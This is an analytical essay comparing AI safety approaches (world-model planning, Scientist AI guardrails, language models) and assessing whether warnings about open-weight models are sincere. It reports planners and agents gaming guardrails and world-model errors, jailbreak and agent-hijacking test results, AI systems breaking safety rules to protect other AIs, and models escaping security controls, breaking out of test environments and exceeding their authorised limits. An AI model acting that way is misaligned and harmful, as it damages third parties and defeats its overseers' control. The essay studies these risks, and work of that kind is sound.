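The losses varied across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while six lost at most 8%. To reduce the losses, Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the planned movements from the predicted results, and penalised plans in which the two disagreed. This raised the final success rate in the door task from 39% to 76%.

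These experiments measured whether plans succeeded and included no guardrails. But the planner would search for plans that score well on guardrails in the same way as it searches for plans that score well on the task, so it could also choose plans that only appear safe. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes the same tendency of planners to favour overly optimistic predictions, and suggests that world models work better for judging plans than for searching for them.

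LeCun's design could address this by estimating its own uncertainty and planning for the worst case, which would make the robot avoid the counter unless it could see behind it. This would work if the system could detect when its world model was likely to be wrong. Tian and colleagues tried several standard ways of detecting unfamiliar predictions, and none reliably distinguished failing plans from working ones. In the door task, the best method based on the model's predictions scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

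LeCun has a large financial interest in his claim. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised more than $1 billion to develop world models. In his lecture slides, he says the company aims to become "the main provider of intelligent systems" and advises researchers interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an enthusiastic interview, LeCun calls prediction of consequences the "only way" to build a reliable agent. The interview acknowledges that Zetta, an investment firm, has invested in AMI Labs.

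But LeCun held these views before he had a company to promote. He told a Harvard audience in March 2024 that language models were "doomed" and "not controllable" while working at Meta, which was releasing its own Llama language models. Although his reputation was already tied to world models, he was criticising his employer's products. This is good evidence that he believes what he says, but much weaker evidence that his guardrails work.

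The AMI Labs home page describes its planned systems as "controllable and safe" but doesn't report any safety tests. LeCun's 2026 slides describe robots planning tasks but don't report any test of whether guardrails prevent harm. A new company may not have a finished system to test, but until AMI Labs publishes results, its safety claim describes a design goal.

### How quickly do small errors add up?

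LeCun also gives a mathematical argument that language models are unreliable. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error that later tokens can't correct, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.01 and n = 500, this is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. In his 2024 slides, he concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions don't fit real answers well. The formula treats every token as equally likely to be wrong and every error as permanent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors mostly occur at a few important tokens, such as those that choose a method or state a key fact. Grammar and context make most of the others easy to predict. Models also revise what they have written.

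The next table shows how much these assumptions matter for an answer with 500 tokens or steps.

| Assumption | Answers that end up correct |
|---|---|
| Every token has a 1% chance of a permanent error | 0.7% |
| The model later corrects nine in ten of these errors | 61% |
| Only 25 tokens have a 1% risk, and the others have a 0.001% risk | 77% |
| Each step has a 1% risk, but the system takes a majority vote of three independent attempts | 86% |

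The formula is also too pessimistic when errors cluster in the same answers. If answers average five errors each, one in ten might contain fifty errors and the other nine none.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting to get a language-model system through more than a million consecutive steps of a 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. With a 1% risk of permanent error at each step, the chance of doing this would be effectively zero. But the puzzle divides into small steps with definite answers, which makes voting much easier than it would be for a business decision.

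Self-correction also has limits. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes how models reliably fix an error when told someone else made it, but miss the same error in their own writing. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. Errors can therefore accumulate, as LeCun argued, but he was wrong to treat this as unavoidable.

His own design has a version of the same problem. To plan several steps ahead, the system feeds each prediction back into the world model to produce the next, so an early mistake can spoil every later prediction. The usual remedy is to carry out part of the plan, look at what happened and plan again. This is also error correction, so a fair comparison would allow it for both designs or for neither.

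LeCun seems to have revised part of his view. His 2024 slides listed maths among the things language models were bad at, but in 2026 he told Gamble that they worked very well for coding and maths. He explained that much of the reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. That may be true, but the formula contains no exception for coding or maths.

In any case, the formula is about correctness, and many wrong answers are harmless. An AI can also cause harm without making a mistake, for example by correctly following a criminal's instructions.

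### Prediction without goals

Bengio thinks the main danger comes from building AI to pursue goals at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which is meant to understand and predict events without trying to bring them about. One part generates theories to explain observations, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that something is true or will happen.

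This proposal treats the human origins of language models as a hazard. People deceive each other and try to stay alive, and a model that learns to imitate them may learn to do the same. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such imitation could explain experiments in which AI systems broke safety rules to protect other AI systems. The human origins that would let Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's greenhouse program understand the word "alive" could also give it bad habits. Scientist AI is supposed to learn that people have these habits without adopting them.

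A system that only makes predictions can still influence the world. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe them. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this by keeping the effects of the system's answers out of its training. They would also ask the system what would happen if it didn't exist, so that it would have nothing to gain from influencing the bank's customers.

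Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer as it gets more computing power. Its training has a single best solution, the correct set of probabilities, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. If they are right, this would be a major advantage, because they think current systems become more prone to deception as developers scale them up. But getting closer to that solution helps only if the training method works as intended. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents a formal argument for a mathematical limit on the risk, and the argument depends on assumptions about how engineers build and train the system.

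Scientist AI's safety doesn't automatically carry over to everything built with it, because someone could put the predictor inside an agent. A programmer could write a program that uses the predictor to find which of 1,000 actions would make the most money, carries out that action and repeats the process. The program would have a goal even though the predictor has none, and the predictor's accuracy would make the program more capable.

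Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI inside an agent as a guardrail. The agent suggests an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks it if the probability is too high. This gives people a second line of defence against an agent they don't trust. But if the agent keeps revising a blocked action until the guardrail approves it, the agent is searching for the guardrail's mistakes, as the planner did in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

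Even an accurate guardrail will block many harmless actions if harmful ones are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of which are harmful, and the guardrail catches 99% of harmful actions while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones. It will stop nearly all ten harmful actions, but also about 10,000 harmless ones. A business that finds these interruptions expensive will want to raise the limit on acceptable risk.

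*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which a world model's predictions guided or constrained a language-model agent. Constraining the agent sometimes provided useful protection, but relying more on the predictions didn't steadily improve safety, and the benefit varied between models and environments. The constraints also made the agent much more expensive to run and could reduce the number of tasks it finished. These predictors weren't Scientist AI, which Bengio would expect to be more honest and better at judging its own uncertainty. Still, the results show that a guardrail based on predictions needs to be tested together with the agent it controls.

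Bengio has said that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). This is difficult for a small organisation, which would have to match the predictive ability of agents from companies with far more money before those agents were in wide use. *AI Safety* also recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, so its case doesn't depend on the predictor being perfect.

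Bengio is developing the idea at LawZero. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he launched it as a non-profit "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives". The Decoder reports that it had almost $30 million in funding from donors including Open Philanthropy and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. LawZero has no shareholders and, unlike AMI Labs, has not said it aims to become the main supplier of AI.

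LawZero is a non-profit, but it still needs grants, good researchers and influence with governments, which are easier to get if people believe that agents are dangerous and that Scientist AI could help. Its donors may already be worried about AI, which gives LawZero more reason to emphasise the danger than to say it has been exaggerated. Its founder's reputation also depends on Scientist AI working. These incentives are weaker than a company's interest in sales, but they could still bias which experiments LawZero runs and publishes.

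Bengio doesn't claim that the technology would be enough on its own. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero has appointed a prominent board partly to deal with that risk. A founder trying only to promote his invention would have little reason to mention it.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies compares the three paradigms at equal capability. Researchers have tested how often language models disclose their reasons, how well planners use world models, and whether predictions can restrain a language-model agent. Developers could use the results to improve each design, but not to rank the three, because the systems did different tasks.

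Safety comparisons need equally capable systems because a weak system can seem safe by failing at its tasks. Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 warehouse jobs and causes nine accidents, while another completes 30 and causes four. The second causes fewer accidents overall but more per completed job (0.13 compared with 0.10). If engineers improved it until it could also complete 90 jobs, its accident rate might rise or fall, and we can't determine which from the original test.

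It would also be hard today to find a task that tests both kinds of AI fairly. Language models work best with text and code, while LeCun wants his world models to control factories and robots. A test on legal documents would favour language models, just as one on video of moving machinery would favour world models. A simulated warehouse might suit both, since it involves written orders, moving objects and people who can get hurt.

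An independent laboratory could first give the systems harmless jobs in the warehouse and adjust the difficulty or computing power until each system completed about 80% of them. It would then introduce hazards that the developers hadn't seen, such as a worker hidden behind a shelf, an order containing malicious instructions, or a shortcut that scores well but damages the goods. All the systems would have the same information and the same power to act. Scientist AI would need an agent that it could supervise, and the laboratory should test that agent with and without its supervision.

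Each developer should set up its own system, for the same reason that a drug company shouldn't choose the dose of a competitor's drug. The setup for a language model would include a monitor that reads the chain of thought. The setup for LeCun's planner would include guardrail costs written before the developers knew about the hidden hazards. The laboratory should record the number and severity of accidents, and how often each system refuses a harmless job.

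Measuring the rate of rare accidents would require many trials. If a system completes 3,000 independent runs without an accident, we can be about 95% confident that its accident rate under those conditions is below one in 1,000. That might be good enough if the accidents are dropped parcels, but not if they happen at a chemical plant.

The laboratory should repeat the comparison as the systems improve, because the ranking could change. Readable reasoning might disappear as language models become more capable, and a better planner might exploit more errors in its world model. Bengio expects Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, and repeated tests could show whether it does. Each developer could state in advance what accident rate would make it withdraw its claim.

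## Are warnings about open-weight AI models a safety argument or a competitive one?

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight AI model's weights, the numbers set during training. People can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. The developer can therefore withdraw a closed model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains that open-weight doesn't mean open-source, because open-source developers also provide what others need to study and rebuild the model, but many people in this dispute use the two terms interchangeably.

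OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their best models closed and charge for access. Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, have released model weights. When OpenAI or Anthropic warns about open-weight models, it is therefore warning about competing products.

### What each side argues and sells

The main safety argument against releasing weights is that nobody can undo the release. If criminals use a closed model to break into computers, its developer can detect them, ban them, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can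 often reverse this training easily.

Anyone can check this argument without trusting a company that sells closed models, but its importance depends on how much harm the model could do. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) warned that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and "the lawless openly diffused frontier" was shrinking. He also suggested that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. A customer could take both remarks as reasons to buy from Anthropic, but the second weakens the warning, because an attacker also needs a model that can handle unfamiliar problems.

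Open weights have safety advantages too. Outside researchers can examine the model itself, as UK AISI does in some of its research. A hospital could run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to the developer, and the developer couldn't later change or discontinue the hospital's copy.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also makes the political argument that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. He made it in an essay published in August 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported on the essay days after a Meta model had hacked another company. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he also warned that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead.

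Meta has commercial reasons to say this. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, explains that Meta's earlier open-weight Llama models gave it influence over other developers, even though its competitors earned more by selling access. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness gave it a way to stand out and ask for government support.

Zuckerberg's position has also changed with Meta's strategy. In 2024 he wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", according to Fortune (2025). Earlier in 2026 Meta declined to release the weights of its Muse Spark model, citing safety, then promised in August to open a version of it (eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*). Meta may have had good technical reasons for both decisions, but its commercial interests changed at the same time, so neither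 is strong evidence of how dangerous the model is.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to suit the firms they govern. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who invests in start-ups, said some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open source.

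The best-known version of the charge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, who wrote on October 14, 2025, that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks was responding to a post by Clark. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

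Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He also replied on X that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and the importance of a federal standard (Gizmodo).

Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He defended the company's support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

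The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups. The argument about customers is weaker, because a start-up that trains its own models may be a competitor. The law could have raised the costs of Anthropic's larger competitors, but OpenAI, Google and Meta had already published safety protocols. Requiring a company to publish its protocols also doesn't stop it from publishing its weights, so SB 53 is poor evidence of a campaign against open models.

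In July 2026 Zuckerberg told the *Financial Times* that banning advanced Chinese models wouldn't be effective (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta's Zuckerberg Warns Against Curbs on Chinese AI Models*). According to To Vima, he also warned that regulatory capture by American AI firms could limit competition in the United States.

That month Anthropic joined the chipmaker Nvidia in opposing blanket bans on open-weight models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). A blanket ban would have removed many of Anthropic's cheaper competitors, so opposing one went against its commercial interest, though Anthropic could still support narrower restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also lobbied for government help against large-scale distillation, in which competitors use the two companies' models to train new ones (Ars Technica, *With new open models,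 Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). Such help would protect the two companies' investments whether or not the resulting models were dangerous.

Companies that favour openness have allies who support it on principle. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* says leaders of closed AI companies have called their more open competitors inherently risky. It argues that government restrictions on open models are a greater threat than the models' security risk, because the restrictions could harm innovation and liberty. This alliance resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, except that both parties want fewer rules.

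### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

In a submission to the US government on March 13, 2025, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025), compared DeepSeek with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. He argued that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models and hand over users' data, and that the models were more willing than others to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud. He also suggested security requirements for the countries the US trusted most, including a possible ban on Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks".

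Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI's proposed ban was meant to cover DeepSeek's online service, its open models or both. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data, so banning the weights would go further than the privacy problem required. Running the model privately wouldn't help if somebody had trained it to misbehave, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

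Lehane was open about the commercial purpose. He wrote that any controls on weights should partly promote American models over Chinese ones, and he asked the federal government to protect American developers from state safety laws. OpenAI was seeking fewer safety rules for itself and a possible ban on a competitor. But Lehane called open versus closed models a "false choice" and said the country needed both, so his target was China more than open weights.

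According to The Decoder, Anthropic's submission focused on how readily DeepSeek provides information about biological weapons. Hosting the model privately wouldn't reduce that danger, and a laboratory could test for it without assuming anything about the Chinese government's intentions.

### What government tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that sells no models, published its tests of DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

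CAISI also tested whether agents would follow instructions planted by an attacker. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents using leading American models. Agents that did sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment. These results support OpenAI's claim about weak safeguards, but CAISI's key findings included no proof that anyone had tampered with the models.

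CAISI's results also don't show that open weights were the cause. CAISI was comparing models by country, and one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, had open weights too. A criminal who downloads gpt-oss can try to remove its safeguards, so its refusals protect the public less than a closed model's do.

CAISI had no products to sell, but its government wanted American companies to win. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The administration had told CAISI in its AI plan to evaluate Chinese models, as Lehane had also suggested in his submission. The measurements could still be accurate, but CAISI had less reason to look for the same faults in American products.

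In July 2026 UK AISI asked the more useful question of how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of closed ones. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks. The table shows which closed model each open one roughly matched, and what each pair cost to run on the tasks that both solved every time. Both closed models are Anthropic's.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Gap between releases | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, closed |
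|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The low prices of open models give Anthropic a strong commercial reason to worry about them, but also let an attacker make far more attempts for the same money.

On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind, so UK AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. During that gap, companies with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses and fix them. A few months make a large difference. If they fix a tenth of the remaining weaknesses each month, 66% are left after four months and 48% after seven.

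The estimate covers only hacking, and UK AISI warned that open models might not match the larger advances closed models had made since April 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published later in July, supports this warning. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of software break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

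But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation had no defenders to notice failed attempts, so a real network would be harder to attack.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Their results therefore compare the models' capabilities and don't measure how much help a criminal could get from each one. A closed model may perform better in hacking tests and still be less useful to criminals if its developer can detect and ban them. The agencies probably need the developers' help to switch off those safeguards, which gives both agencies a reason to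 stay on good terms with closed AI companies.

Moonshot released the weights after the test, according to TechInformed. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it isn't neutral, but investigators can look for the attacks it describes.

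### What OpenAI's pauses show

Closed weights didn't prevent accidents in 2026. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their models had escaped security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. The open-weight model Kimi K3 also broke out of a UK AISI test environment, although Ding and Anderson report that it didn't try to break into other companies' websites.

In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Both decisions could reduce OpenAI's sales and give competitors time to catch up, so they are much better evidence that its safety concerns are sincere than a speech about safety would be.

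The incidents weaken this signal, however. Suppose a company that considers its models dangerous would pause training 80% of the time, and a company that doesn't would pause 10% of the time. A pause then has a likelihood ratio of 8. But after public security failures, a company worried only about lawsuits and its reputation might pause 50% of the time, which would lower the ratio to 1.6.

Even if OpenAI was completely sincere, its decisions were about its own models. They show that it thought an advanced agent could be dangerous, which makes it more worrying that people might later run a similar model without supervision. But they are not evidence that keeping the weights closed makes an agent behave well.

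They also don't demonstrate the main advantage of closed weights, which is that the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model after release. Closed developers have no such advantage before release, because a company planning an open release can also pause training or cancel the release, as Meta did when it held back Muse Spark.

Zuckerberg drew the opposite lesson from the summer's incidents. According to To Vima, he said a start-up that an OpenAI model had hacked had needed open models to repair the damage. If a closed model's safeguards block legitimate security work, they can leave defenders worse off. That is a reason to have capable open models available or to give defenders better access to closed ones, but it doesn't justify publishing every new model immediately.

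### When profit rewards safety

Companies sometimes make products safer because it is profitable. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identified three business reasons for safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product. It sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving the use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful. None was mainly about dangers from AI systems interacting with each other. The companies may have done other, unpublished work, but the pattern suggests they favoured safety research that also improved their products.

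*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one AI company sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses money. Both the AI company and the agencies can pay for extra training data that makes such accidents rarer.

In Tsoy's model, competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants lower accident costs than the others. The AI company may spend too little, because it shares the benefit with its customers. For example, suppose the company charges a flat subscription and gets half of the gain, its training data is only partly relevant to travel (a transfer parameter of 0.5), and the agencies also buy their own data. The company then buys a quarter of the safety data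 that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies make up the shortfall, but each pays separately for improvements that the AI company could have provided to all of them.

In this model, developers profit from safety because the paying customer suffers the accident. That fits the agent hijacking CAISI measured, since a business whose agent sends out its passwords has good reason to choose another model. It doesn't fit a criminal who uses a model to attack a stranger, because the stranger isn't the developer's customer and the criminal prefers a model without safeguards. A developer that gives its weights away also collects no access fee that could rise as the model became safer. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and mentions open-weight providers only as a possible extension.

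Regulators therefore have more reason to intervene over misuse than over faults that mostly harm the buyer. Banning all open weights would still be too broad, because many open models add little to what criminals can already download. Banning only Chinese models would leave out American open-weight models, which are just as impossible to recall.

Developers have options between immediate release and a permanent ban, and some Chinese companies have tried them. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced its Hy4 model's hacking abilities before releasing it, and Alibaba published its latest Qwen model without the weights. Z.AI reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing the weights. China's government was increasing its scrutiny of AI at the time, including through a proposed export ban on some models, so these measures are little evidence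 of the companies' sincerity.

A narrower rule could require an outside test before any developer published the weights of a highly capable model. If the model was much better at attacks than anything people could already download, the developer would have to wait while defenders used it to find and fix weaknesses. The rule would apply equally to open-weight models from Meta, Moonshot and OpenAI. Zuckerberg's objection about foreign competitors would still matter if only American companies had to wait, so the rule would work best if China adopted a similar one. The testers would also have to keep raising the threshold, because delaying a model does little good once people can download an equally capable one.
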